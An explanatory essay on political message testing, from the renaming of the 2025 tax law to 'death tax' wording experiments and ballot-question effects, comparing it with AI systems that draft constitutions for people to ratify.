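# How political message testing wins approval for fixed policies, and what it teaches about AI systems that draft values for people to ratify

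## What is message testing, and why compare it with AI drafting?

Message testing means trying out wordings and arguments on samples of people to find those that most raise support for a policy or candidate. Political consultants, pollsters and advocacy groups do it routinely, often for a policy whose content they regard as settled. Some AI researchers now build systems that draft values or rules for people to approve. If developers select or train such a system for approval, its job is much like the consultant's, which is to produce a text that people will accept.

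Republicans' renaming of an American tax law is a recent example of message testing for a fixed policy. Congress passed President Donald Trump's tax and spending package in July 2025 as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and it polled badly. Two months later Tony Fabrizio, the top pollster of Trump's 2024 campaign, presented polling data to House Republicans and told them to start calling the law the "Working Families Tax Cut". Richard Hudson, the head of the party's House campaign arm, gave this account in the Washington Examiner's *Republicans embrace White House nudge to rename ‘big beautiful bill’*. Another member who attended, Mike Kennedy, told the Deseret News (2025) that the advisers had found some messages "more resonant with voters than others". The law itself did not change. By April 2026 an unnamed Republican senator was saying, in NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Agonize as Trump Tramples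 on Tax Cut Message*, that the new name polled much higher than the old one. Roll Call's *How to serve up a year-old bill* (2026) compares the Republican case with that of Joe Biden, a Democrat, who said in 2023 that he wished he had not called his climate, tax and health law the Inflation Reduction Act.

### What a message test measures

A message-testing survey tries out possible campaign messages or advertisements, often including hostile ones, on a random sample of voters, typically 400 to 1,500 (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2022). Interviewers may also give people new information. According to the AAPC, the trade association of American political consultants, this is meant to simulate the debate a campaign might bring and show how voters would respond. The survey's purpose is to measure opinion, whereas a "push poll" is a mass telephone campaign that is passed off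 as research and aims to change votes directly.

*Winning with One Big Beautiful Bill* reports some of the scores from tests of messages about the same tax law by an advocacy group, America's New Majority Project. The group scored each message by how many points it raised support for Republicans. "Extending the Trump Tax Cuts of 2017" raised it by 2 points, while a message about ending taxes on tips and overtime and cutting taxes for families and seniors raised it by 17. The group also concluded that voters think of the 2017 extension as a tax increase that Congress stopped, and it advised Republicans to describe it that way.

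That test varies both the wording for a single provision (an extension, or an increase averted) and the choice of which provision to mention. Republican strategists made the second kind of choice when they told members of Congress to treat the law as a "menu", according to Roll Call. Testing either one counts as message testing as long as the policy itself does not change.

Consultants have a small set of standard tools for this:

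- A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few people, whom the consultant recruits to find phrases and objections. It is far too small to measure support.
- In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a speech or advertisement, which gives a continuous record of the moments they liked and disliked.
- A split-sample experiment is a survey that randomly gives respondents different wordings, so that differences in their answers show the effect of the wording. With 500 people on each side and opinion about evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six points.

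The split-sample experiment detects a framing effect, which is a change in opinion that comes from describing the same matter differently.

Polls can also be used to choose a policy, and people often confuse this with message testing, since the questionnaires may look alike. In message testing, the client uses the answers only to decide how to talk about the policy. The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro built their book *Politicians Don't Pander* around this distinction, and they call using opinion research to choose a policy's presentation and not its content "crafted talk". A review in the Claremont Review of Books points to a case, described in the book, where polls changed the policy itself. After the Democrats' heavy losses in the 1994 elections, President Bill Clinton moved his positions on welfare and the budget towards the midpoint of public opinion.

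Testing a text for clarity is also different from message testing, because a clarity test has right answers and a message test measures only support. The tester gives people a text and asks them what it means, including who pays, how much, and what happens if the measure fails. The best version is the one that most readers understand correctly, whether or not they like what it says. In practice people confuse the two tests, partly because campaigners defend a popular wording as a clear one. Trump said that his law's old name "was good for getting it approved" but no good for explaining the contents, and Representative Dusty Johnson told the Washington Examiner that the new name better described the law's "biggest win". That may be true, but a clarity test of the new name would also ask people what else they thought the law did, and the Deseret News reports that it reduces federal funding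 for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by $1 trillion.

### Proposing and ratifying

Tested wording matters most when the public can only say yes or no. Suppose a town council wants to borrow $40 million to repair its schools, and the law requires the voters' consent. This is an example of propose-and-ratify, in which one party (the drafter) writes a proposal and another (the ratifier) can only accept or reject it. Here the council is the drafter and the voters are the ratifiers. The status quo is whatever stays in force if the voters say no, in this case no loan and unrepaired schools. The ballot language is the official title, question, summary and explanation that voters receive.

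A yes vote in this procedure shows that the voter prefers the measure to the status quo, but not what loan the voter would have proposed. A voter might think $25 million would be about right and dislike an error in either direction equally. The proposal is $15 million away from that ideal and the status quo is $25 million away, so the voter says yes. The same voter would also say yes to a loan of just under $50 million.

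A drafter can therefore win votes by changing how people picture the status quo as well as how they picture the proposal. David Winston, a Republican pollster, argued in Roll Call that part of the challenge with the tax law was to make people aware of what would have happened had it not passed.

### The AI version

In the AI version, a system generates candidate values or rules, and people endorse or reject them. These are often set out in a "constitution", which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured statement of the principles, values and boundaries that an AI system should follow, including how to weigh them in difficult cases. A developer then trains a model on the constitution, first using answers that a model has revised to reflect extracts from it, and then through reinforcement learning, in which feedback based on the constitution replaces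 human judgments. Anthropic uses this method for its Claude models. Language models can also do much of the drafting of the constitution itself.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. It starts with the reasons people wrote for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and with their general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each of these as one or more principles. A second program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing, and a language model condenses the core of each group into a single candidate principle. Candidates drawn from people's reasons are scored on how well they predict which answers people preferred. Candidates drawn from general statements are scored on how close in meaning the principles in their group are, which serves as a rough stand-in for consensus. The highest-scoring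 candidates, ten in the paper's experiments, become the constitution.

The researchers say explicitly that this produces only a candidate set of principles. None of the people who supplied the raw material have seen the finished principles, so the scores are not votes, and the procedure has no ratification step. The researchers write that developers should go back to the people concerned before training a model on the result.

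Ratification gives those people real but limited power. Beltoft and colleagues borrow a "ladder" of citizen participation from the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein. At the bottom, officials stage participation to legitimate a decision they have already made. In the middle, they consult citizens but are not bound by the answers. At the top, citizens share control. Ratifiers do not fit neatly on any rung, because they can reject the text, which puts them above people who are merely consulted, but they write none of it.

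### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people might ratify values a machine has worked out is older than language models. It belongs to an approach called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the approach in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). People may not know what they really want or what is good for them, so they could hand part of the work of choosing values to the AI instead of writing down a guess.

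*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early and influential version of this idea. In its simplest illustration, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further, and should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would find the values by following a procedure that its programmers specify.

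In case the procedure went wrong, Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could likewise halt the process but not adjust its results: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." This is propose-and-ratify, with one ratifier judging a very large proposal. Yudkowsky was uneasy about the idea because a person from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might well have rejected it for bad reasons.

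The same essay has a rule about retries that is directly relevant to message testing. If the first result is unacceptable, the programmers may try again, but Yudkowsky allowed them about three attempts and called it gerrymandering to search through many acceptable results for one they especially liked. He counted three attempts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. By the same measure, a choice among sixteen options is worth 4 bits and a choice among a thousand about 10. A drafter that can produce and score a thousand versions overnight can therefore have considerable influence over the result, even if every version looks reasonable on its own.

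### Reward models

To score that many drafts, a developer needs something faster than a survey. The usual instrument is a reward model, a model that learns to predict how people will rate or respond to an output. In the common method, people see pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each output a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers so that the following formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible:

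P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, about 73% of people should prefer it, and if A leads by two points, about 88% should.

A developer can use these scores in two ways. One is to generate several drafts and keep the one that scores best. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups to endorse, works roughly this way. The other is to train the drafting system on the scores, so that it produces high-scoring text at the first attempt. Selection leaves rejected drafts that an outsider could in principle inspect, but training may leave none, because the system has already learned to produce text that wins approval.

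### The parallel and the main difference

The consultant and the AI drafter have four parts in common.

| | Message testing | AI drafting for approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafter | A consultant who works for a client with a settled policy | An AI system that works for its developer |
| Candidate texts | Names, slogans, summaries, arguments | Principles, rules, whole constitutions |
| Measure of approval | Support in a sample of voters | People's ratings, or a reward model's prediction of them |
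| Selection on that measure | The client campaigns on the wording that scores best | The developer keeps the best-scoring draft, or trains the system to write more like it |

The procedure of Bell and colleagues has all four parts, but its measure is loose. It scores agreement with past choices and closeness of meaning, without asking anyone whether they approve. A drafter that picks the best-scoring parts also may not produce the best-scoring document. Representative Johnson found it "a little odd" that the tax law was less popular than its components. Bell and colleagues found a different mismatch when they compared their constitution with one from an earlier method. Of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the new one as a whole, but a separate group who rated the principles one at a time showed no clear preference.

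The main difference is what the drafter may change. Let A(*c*, *w*) be the approval for a proposal with content *c* and wording *w*. A consultant usually receives *c* from the client and looks for the *w* that maximizes A. An AI drafter may search over both. For the school loan, the consultant would test titles for a $40 million measure, while an AI drafter could also test a $30 million loan or one with capped interest, trying a dozen titles for each. Some of the gain in approval would then come from proposals closer to what people want, as when a politician polls to choose a policy, and some from better phrasing, but the approval score doesn't separate the two.

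That comparison has exceptions. Human drafters sometimes change a measure's content after a bad poll. And an AI system can be in the same position as the consultant. If a separate process has already fixed the values, as in indirect normativity, and the system only writes them up for the ratifiers, it can optimize only the wording.

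## How do consultants test the wording of a policy that is already decided?

A consultant whose client has settled the policy usually starts with a baseline poll and focus groups, lists candidate phrases, tests them and picks a winner. The consultant then writes a memo to train speakers to repeat the winning phrase, and runs tracking polls to see whether opinion moves. Clients rarely publish this work, but two American campaigns left fairly full records. In 2009, the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo, *The Language of Healthcare 2009*, for the Republican campaign against Barack Obama's health reform, and it soon leaked. Researchers for the campaign for same-sex marriage published many of their findings.

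### From the first poll to a list of phrases

The baseline poll measures what people think before the campaign tries to persuade them. In Luntz's poll, 12% said the health system was in crisis and another 57.5% said it was seriously troubled. He therefore told Republicans not to deny there was a crisis, because listeners who held these views would ignore whatever came next. About 60% picked "too profit-driven" as a leading problem, so he told Republicans to stop talking about free markets and competition. When the radio programme On the Media asked whether Republicans would find that hard, Luntz replied that they were changing their tone, not their principles.

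Consultants use the same poll to decide whom to target. Luntz warned Republicans not to expect to reach everyone, since a third of the public supported universal care, and he wrote for the "persuadables". In the marriage campaign, Lanae Erickson's *Commitment* (2011) reported a survey in which Third Way, a centre-left think tank, asked 1,000 likely voters to rate their comfort with same-sex marriage from 0 to 10. About 30% answered 0 or 1, and 26% answered 9 or 10. Erickson wanted to persuade the 44% in between.

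A baseline poll can't show which argument would move people, and it covers only the questions the pollster thought to ask, so consultants also use focus groups. *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson, 2011) describes four groups in Oregon whose members were asked what came to mind at the word "marriage". They talked mostly about lifetime commitment and partnership. For a 2002 memo on the environment, Luntz drew on a participant's remark that "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. The Conversation quotes the passage in which he advised Republicans to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming". Focus groups are small, so a remark like this only gives the consultant something to test.

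Next the consultant writes the list of phrases to test. Luntz set his out in boxes headed "words that work", and occasionally included a box of words that don't work. The list limits every later step, because a test can only rank the phrases on it. If those phrases all rest on the same mistaken argument, the winning phrase will too.

### What the tests can show

Luntz tested his language in dial sessions in April 2009, and Democrats soon did the same. According to KFF Health News' *War Of Words On Health Reform*, the pollster Celinda Lake and a liberal group called the Herndon Alliance had 1,200 people use dials online to react to phrases from both sides. Lake recommended promising "an American solution", "peace of mind" and a "choice" of plans and doctors. Dial tests can't show whether people would vote differently, whether they would remember a phrase a week later, or what they would think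 after hearing an opponent's response.

A different weakness of survey questions is that the pollster chooses the alternatives. Luntz's national survey asked people to imagine a government health plan that cost 20% less than their present one and gave them "many but not all" of their present benefits and choices. About 63% said they would rather pay for the more expensive private plan. Luntz acknowledged the effect of the wording, writing that if you ask a certain question a certain way, "you change the game entirely". The answers measure how people weigh price against benefits in an imaginary plan. House Democrats had not yet introduced their bill, but Luntz told Republicans that the legislation offered Americans exactly this choice.

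A split-sample experiment is the best of these tools for isolating the effect of wording, but many message polls ask the same people twice instead. In Erickson's survey, people heard attacks on same-sex marriage and later heard messages in favour of it. Of those who were at 5 on the comfort scale after the attacks, 15% had moved up to between 6 and 8 by the end. Erickson credits the message about commitment, but she reports no control group that heard something else and does not say how many people moved down. Some of the rise may have come from the attacks wearing off.

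Her comparison between messages also doesn't cleanly measure what the word "commitment" adds. The commitment message convinced 61% of respondents, while 52% agreed that marriage is a basic human right that gay people should not be denied. But the commitment message was a whole paragraph that also invoked family, friends and the Golden Rule, while the rights message was one sentence. Respondents were also asked whether they agreed with the rights message, rather than whether it was convincing.

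Erickson cites a bigger effect from a 2008 survey by Public Religion Research. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 29% to 43% when the question added that the law would guarantee that no church would have to marry gay couples. It is hard to say whether this clause changed the policy's wording or its content. Erickson regards the guarantee as restating protections already in the Constitution, which would make the law the same with or without it. But to respondents who didn't know about those protections, it looked like a different law. The clause may have won support by correcting that misunderstanding, but only a clarity test could confirm this.

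### Picking the winner and making people repeat it

Clients sometimes want a phrase other than the one with the highest average score. Erickson recommended dropping the argument from rights when addressing people in the middle. It appealed to committed supporters, but the campaign could already count on them. Luntz found that even Republicans disliked criticism of Obama by name, and told speakers to attack "Washington bureaucrats" instead.

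Consultants then train politicians to use the chosen words. Luntz wrote that every Republican should use his words from that day on, and On the Media could soon play clips of the phrase "government takeover" from an advertisement, a cable news programme and a speech in Congress. Luntz had chosen "takeover" over "control" because it was more frightening. Asked whether it was accurate, he said that depended on what became of the proposed government insurance plan, and added that Democrats called the plan a "public option" because a "government option" was unpopular. *PolitiFact's Lie of the Year* (Holan and Adair, 2010) named "government takeover" the lie of the year.

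Other organisations have enforced phrases in their own ways. Jack Faris, who led a small-business lobby in the 1990s, wanted his staff to say "death tax" instead of "estate tax" and made them pay a dollar into a pizza fund whenever they forgot, according to Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'*. Luntz later put "estate tax" on a list of "14 Words Never to Use". On the Democratic side, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that Lake told activists never to say "Medicare for all" and to offer a "choice of public and private plans".

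The last step is tracking polls, which repeat a question over weeks or months. They show whether opinion has changed but are poor at showing why, because the other side's campaign and outside events can also change it. Both problems come up in the marriage campaign.

### How the marriage campaign changed its argument

In November 2004, when only 31% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, voters in 11 states approved bans on it. Early polls had found that most people opposed marriage for gay couples, but that an even larger majority thought it unfair to deny them protections such as hospital visits. The campaign for same-sex marriage therefore made advertisements about rights. One that ran in Colorado in 2006, in favour of civil unions, showed a man sitting alone in a hospital corridor because he was not legally his partner's family. Such advertisements did well in poll after poll, according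 to Courtney Cuff and Bobby Clark in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, but by 2009 the movement had lost 30 statewide votes.

Researchers in Oregon then asked people why "couples like you" get married, and 72% answered that it was to acknowledge their love and commitment publicly. When the question was about same-sex couples, 42% said that they wanted rights and benefits, and another 22% didn't know. To these voters, a campaign about hospital visits and pensions seemed to confirm that gay couples wanted something other than marriage. A viewer who felt sorry for the man in the corridor could also decide that civil unions would solve his problem, and Erickson found that many people in the middle supported civil unions but not marriage. The tested message may well have raised support for civil unions instead of the policy it was meant to promote.

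The new argument was that gay couples wanted to marry for the same reasons as anyone else. To develop it, the advocacy group Freedom to Marry persuaded rival organisations to hand over more than 85 private studies. *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon*, by Zepatos and Hatalsky, two of the people in charge, describes confidential monthly meetings at which the groups circulated draft polls, and a shared pollster who could apply what she learned for one client to the next. Freedom to Marry then gave sample advertisements and toolkits to more than 30 partner organisations. In one advertisement in Maine in 2012, grandparents married for 59 years said they wanted their granddaughter to be able to marry her partner. That November the movement won all four statewide votes on marriage.

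It's hard to tell how much of this the new message achieved. The people telling the story worked for the cause, though Cuff and Clark warn against reducing the victory to messaging. National support rose from 42% in 2010 to 55% in 2015, but by Erickson's account support had already doubled in the 15 years before her report, when the campaign was mostly using the old message. The defeats are also ambiguous, because a campaign can gain several points from an advertisement and still lose in a state where most voters start out opposed. The firmest finding is that "resonating" with viewers in a poll was a bad predictor of winning.

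### The tax law's new name

Polling played a part in the renaming of President Trump's tax law in 2025, but the public evidence doesn't show that the new name itself was tested. When Congress passed the law in July, recent polls put support for it between 23% and 38%, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Vice President JD Vance still called it the "One Big Beautiful Bill" in Pennsylvania and Ohio that summer, but by late August, in Georgia, he called it only the "Working Families Tax Cut". An anonymous White House official said the old name "definitely does not help, and our polling has started to reflect that", as quoted in RedState's *Trump Administration Quietly Rebrands 'One Big Beautiful Bill,' White House Explains Why* (2025). The pollster Tony Fabrizio then briefed House Republicans in early September.

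The official was talking about the old name. Representative Mike Kennedy said after the briefing that some messages had resonated more than others, but he was talking about messages on particular policies. Neither remark shows that anyone had tested the two names on separate halves of a sample. House Speaker Mike Johnson denied that the change was a rebranding. The Fiscal Times' *Republicans Try to Rebrand Their Unpopular ‘Big Beautiful Bill’* (2025) quotes him as saying that Democrats and the media had misrepresented a law whose individual provisions were "wildly popular".

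The tracking polls don't show whether the new name worked. Morning Consult (2025) found net support for the law at a record low, but that was less than a week after the briefing, too soon to judge the name's effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July 2026 Republicans had largely stopped mentioning the law by name and were talking about its tax cuts. Democrats were telling their candidates to campaign against it. The unnamed senator who said the new name polled much better may still have been right, because a name can poll better without adding much support for a law that opponents keep describing in their own words.

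### When the client also writes the ballot question

American cities and school districts often hire pollsters before they ask voters for a tax or a loan. They test wording the same way political consultants do, but they may also be able to put the winning phrase into the ballot language. Suppose a council wants to borrow $40 million for its schools. In its poll, 52% of one half-sample support "a $40 million school loan", while 61% of the other half support "repairing leaking roofs and unsafe wiring in our schools", which doesn't mention the cost. The pollster Frank Luntz could only ask politicians to repeat his phrases, and their opponents could answer with phrases of their own. If the council's phrase is on the ballot, every voter will have it in front of them when they vote.

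A council that polls early enough can also ask about a smaller loan in the same questionnaire. An outsider would then have to compare the proposal before and after the poll to see whether the council had changed the policy or only the wording.

### Do politicians use polls mainly for this?

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro think that American national politicians use "crafted talk" to try to enact the policies they and their activists favour and still be re-elected. Politicians choose words that make their policy look like what the public wants, which the book calls simulating responsiveness. They do this mainly by "priming", which means repeating a consideration such as "big government" until people judge the proposal by it. Jacobs and Shapiro expect this to affect opinions about a particular proposal more than people's underlying values.

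Jacobs and Shapiro's main case is President Bill Clinton's health plan of 1993–94. They argue that ideology, personal preference and the demands of allies shaped the plan, and that the White House tracked public opinion to decide how to present it. The presentation failed, and support fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, as the fight between the parties and the press coverage of it turned people's attention from the good of the country to what they might lose themselves. Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that crafted talk works better against a proposal than for one, since an opponent only has to make people uncertain. Luntz seems to have agreed. In 2009 he told House Republicans that they would not get what they wanted but "you can kill what they're trying to do", according to *Will Republicans Work with Democrats for Health Care Reform?* (2009),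 a press release from the office of Steny Hoyer, a Democratic leader. Congress passed Obama's reform the next year.

The idea that leaders use polls in this way is much older than the Clinton plan. Hadley Cantril, who supplied Franklin Roosevelt with polls, wrote that as far as he knew the president never altered his goals because opinion was against him. He also compared Roosevelt to a general reading intelligence reports (both quoted in Sudman 1982). But Cantril was an admiring adviser, and his comparison would also fit a president who used polls to change his goals, since a general can use intelligence reports to choose a different battle.

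Evidence on the other side comes from Germany, where a Green politician sued the government for its secret opinion research and obtained 125 reports that had gone to Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet. *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* (Hager and Hilbig, 2020) compared what the government published shortly before and shortly after each report arrived. The exact day of arrival depended largely on contracts and fieldwork, so a sudden change at that point probably came from the report. Research assistants scored how far each text agreed with majority opinion, from −3 to 3, without knowing which texts came after a report. Agreement rose by about 0.2 points, which is more than half a standard deviation because most scores lay close to zero.

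This is better causal evidence than a case study can give, though the estimate rests on only 214 pairs of texts and reports. The shift in position was clear only for less prominent topics. On prominent ones, ministers changed what they talked about, but the researchers could not detect a change in position. The study also measures speech, not legislation. In the researchers' example, six days after a report said that Germans were worried about rising energy prices, a press release said that Merkel sympathised with such concerns. She could do that without changing her energy policy, and a critic could call it simulated responsiveness.

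The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Jacobs and Shapiro write mostly about large, visible fights. They accept that polls shape some smaller decisions, and some bigger ones close to a presidential election, such as the 1996 minimum wage increase. Hager and Hilbig find that politicians shift in response to polls where few voters are watching. Their result counts against any claim that politicians use polls only to choose their words.

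### Is it manipulation or explanation?

Jacobs and Shapiro call the search for alluring words manipulation, using the political scientist John Zaller's definition of manipulation as moving people to opinions they would not hold "if aware of the best available information and analysis". This definition depends on the opinion people end up with, not on how the speaker found the words. Whether or not a phrase was tested, it can be manipulation if it misleads voters, but not if it brings them closer to what they would think if they were well informed. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books similarly asks how citizens could be protected from bad rhetoric without losing the kind that informs and educates them. Applying Zaller's definition requires some idea of what informed people would think, which consultants' approval scores do not provide.

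Consultants say they are explaining the policy. Cantril's work for Roosevelt shows what they mean. One of his surveys found that farmers knew very little about the administration's farm programme, although farm groups in Washington apparently assumed they were well informed. He advised that a speech on the subject should aim above all to clarify, using simple phrasing instead of emotional oratory if necessary.

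Luntz has defended "death tax" on the same grounds. In a 2004 remark that Zaretsky quotes in *I was framed!*, he said that nobody really knows what an estate is, but everyone knows what it means "to be taxed when you die". He has a point about the word "estate", and the new name does make clear when the tax is due. But it also wrongly suggests that everyone pays. In 2001, only about 2% of the Americans who died left an estate that owed the tax. A consultant testing the two names for clarity would have asked people who pays it.

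Luntz's later career makes the defence harder to accept as a general one. In the 2002 memo he advised Republicans to say that a climate treaty would handcuff America's ability to make the environment "cleaner, safer and healthier". Some years later he tested arguments for climate legislation, and Mother Jones' *The First Rule of Fighting Climate Change* reports that he recommended "cleaner", "healthier" and "safer". By 2019 he accepted that climate change was real and man-made, and he urged Senate Democrats in testimony to promise a "cleaner, safer, healthier world". He had changed his mind about the policy but kept the words, so a voter who heard them could not have told which policy they were for.

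## How much approval can better wording win?

In published experiments, changing the wording has moved support for a policy by between about zero and about 40 percentage points. The effect tends to be small when both wordings give people the same idea of the policy, and large when one of them changes what people think the question is about. Researchers have tested "estate tax" against "death tax" several times, with conflicting results, though campaigners often cite that switch as proof that a name can turn opinion around.

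### The "death tax"

The best-known figure comes from Frank Luntz. The Luntz Research Companies reported, in the memo that lists "estate tax" among the words never to use, that 68% of Americans thought the "inheritance/estate tax" was unfair, while 78% thought the "death tax" was unfair. Business Insider called this a "10-point swing" and credited the label with helping to turn the public against the tax. But people can think a tax is unfair and still want to keep it. Luntz gave no percentages for repeal, writing only that a "narrow majority" would repeal the estate tax and an "overwhelming majority" the death tax. He also gave no sample size and didn't say whether different people answered the two questions.

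In an experiment in the 2002 American National Election Study, a large academic survey, respondents randomly received one of two versions of a question. Both versions, printed in full in Bartels's *A Tale of Two Tax Cuts* (2006), began by mentioning talk of "doing away with the tax on large inheritances". One then called it the "estate tax" and the other the "death tax", and both asked whether the respondent favoured doing away with it. Repeal won 72% with "estate tax" and 75% with "death tax", according to Good Authority's *Public Relations and the “Death Tax”* (2008).

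That gap could be due to chance. Krupnikov, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal*, reprint an analysis by Bartels that adjusts for party, income and political knowledge. The estimated effect of the label was about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually require a ratio of about 2 to call an effect significant. When Krupnikov and colleagues analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, they found no significant effect in either party. The label may still have had an effect. With about 1,350 answers divided evenly between the two versions, a three-point gap is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −2 to +8 points, so the experiment is evidence against a ten-point effect on that question but not against a five-point one.

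Later research did find a difference. Ipsos' *United States Tax Policy*, an April 2017 poll for National Public Radio, asked 507 people whether "the estate tax should be abolished" and another 503 whether "the death tax" should be. In the first group 65% agreed, and in the second 76% did. Ipsos puts the uncertainty at about five points either way for each group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18 points. Most of the difference came from Democrats, whose support for abolition was 51% with "estate tax" and 71% with "death tax". Among Republicans, support was 81% and 83%.

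At around the same time, Eric Schoenberg and Jonathan Westfall asked 1,241 Americans whether they favoured or opposed a tax, using one of five names for it. Schoenberg, who belongs to a group of millionaires that campaigns for progressive taxes, wrote in HuffPost that the "death tax" had significantly less support than any of the other four, but he didn't say how much less. The survey also told about half the people given each name that only those with more than $5.5 million, the richest 0.1%, pay the tax. More than half of the people told this favoured the tax, compared with about a quarter of the others.

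This effect of information may explain why the studies differ. In 2002, both versions of the question included the description "the tax on large inheritances", so even people who heard "death tax" had a clue that it falls on the rich. The Ipsos question had no description, and the words "death tax" alone suggest that everybody pays.

The figures for Democrats fit this explanation. Krupnikov and colleagues looked at another survey, from 2003, that asked whether most families or only a few have to pay the tax. Democrats who answered correctly were 27 points less likely to favour repeal than Democrats who didn't, while among Republicans the difference was 7 points. If knowing who pays matters mostly to Democrats, a name that obscures it should mostly move Democrats, as happened in the Ipsos poll. In 2002, when everyone heard the description, the label's estimated effect on Democrats was close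 to zero. Schoenberg's study varied both the name and the amount of information, so it could test the explanation directly, but he doesn't report the label's effect in the informed and uninformed groups.

Sampling error could also explain the difference between the 2002 and 2017 results, since a true effect of about six points would fit within both surveys' margins. The order of Ipsos' questions may also have widened the gap. Earlier in the questionnaire, all respondents judged whether it was true that the estate tax affects less than 1% of people inheriting. Those who later saw "estate tax" could connect it with that statement, but some of those who saw "death tax" may not have realised it was the same tax.

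None of this shows that the label made the tax unpopular. *Death tax, where is thy sting?* (2014) collects polls from before 2002, when the phrase began to appear regularly in the New York Times. In 2000, 71% favoured eliminating "the inheritance tax", and in 1997, 70% favoured phasing it out. Republicans were already using the phrase, so it may have influenced these polls. But Good Authority cites a 1935 survey, taken during the Great Depression, in which 52% of Americans wanted no limit on how much one person could inherit.

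Bartels also found support for repeal that the "death tax" label could hardly explain. He found that 64% wanted to repeal the tax even among people with family incomes below $50,000 who wanted more government spending, disliked the growth of inequality, blamed it partly on government policy and thought the rich paid too little tax. He had already written in The American Prospect's *unenlightened self interest* (2004) that calling it a "death tax" raised support for repeal by only a few points, and that correcting people's mistakes about who pays would probably not produce widespread support for the tax. Schoenberg's result is some evidence against the second claim, at least for people who have just heard the correction.

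The options people were offered seem to have mattered more than the tax's name. A 2001 poll told people that the tax applied only to estates worth more than $1 million, and let them choose between eliminating it, exempting small businesses and family farms, and leaving it alone. Only 39% chose to eliminate it, while 30% chose the exemption. Other surveys had found about 70% for repeal. That difference of about 30 points is far larger than any gap between the two names, though it comes from comparing separate surveys, not from an experiment. Many people who would vote yes to repeal apparently preferred a smaller change, which a yes-or-no ballot would not show.

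### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

A much larger wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Since the 1980s, it has asked some randomly chosen respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Tom Smith reported that about a quarter said the country spent too little on welfare, while more than six in ten said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. The survey has repeatedly found a large gap since then.

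People asked about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not have been answering the same question. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are two names for one tax, but "welfare" has no exact meaning. One person may take it to mean cash payments to adults who could work, and take "assistance to the poor" to include food, medical care and help for children. That person could consistently want less spending on the first and more on the second. Some of the gap of about 40 points therefore comes from differences in what people thought the money was for.

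The values an AI system might draft for ratification are more like "welfare" than like the estate tax, because readers supply their own examples of words such as "fairness", "autonomy" and "harm". That gives a drafter more room to gain approval by swapping one word for another than the "death tax" experiments suggest, though nobody can infer the size of the gain from a question about public spending.

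### Wording on the ballot

The most striking experiment on ballot language comes from Pennsylvania. In 2016 the state asked voters to raise the age at which judges must retire from 70 to 75. The question on the November ballot gave the new age but not the current one, and opponents went to court, calling it "manifestly deceptive". Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, describes what happened when the Franklin & Marshall College Poll randomly gave registered voters one of three versions that September:

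| Version of the question | Would vote yes |
| --- | --- |
| The wording on the November ballot | 64% |
| The earlier wording, meant for the spring primary | 45% |
| A version in everyday language, written by the pollsters | 37% |

Yost doesn't give the number of people in each group, but chance would rarely produce gaps this large in a statewide poll. He thinks the most likely cause is that the question omitted the current retirement age. Although the wording contains no false statement, a voter who didn't know that judges already had to retire at 70 could easily read the November question as a proposal to introduce a retirement age. Someone who wanted older judges to leave the bench might then vote for a measure that let them stay five years longer. A clarity test would have caught this by asking people when judges would have to retire if the measure failed.

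In the actual vote the measure passed by only 51% to 49%. Yost suggests that news coverage of the court case had taught voters what the question meant, which would explain why the result was closer than the 64% in his poll. That is plausible, but people also make up or change their minds between September and November, and the vote doesn't show how much each contributed. A shift of little more than one point would have changed the result, so the wording could have decided it even if the campaign had removed almost all of the wording's effect.

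Other research finds that ballot wording matters, most of it without such a dramatic omission. *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions* (Hastings and Cann, 2014) found that changing a measure's title can change support for it. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (Barber and colleagues, 2017) showed that support also depends on how the wording presents the status quo. The Pennsylvania experiment is an example, since its versions differed mainly in what they told voters about the current rule.

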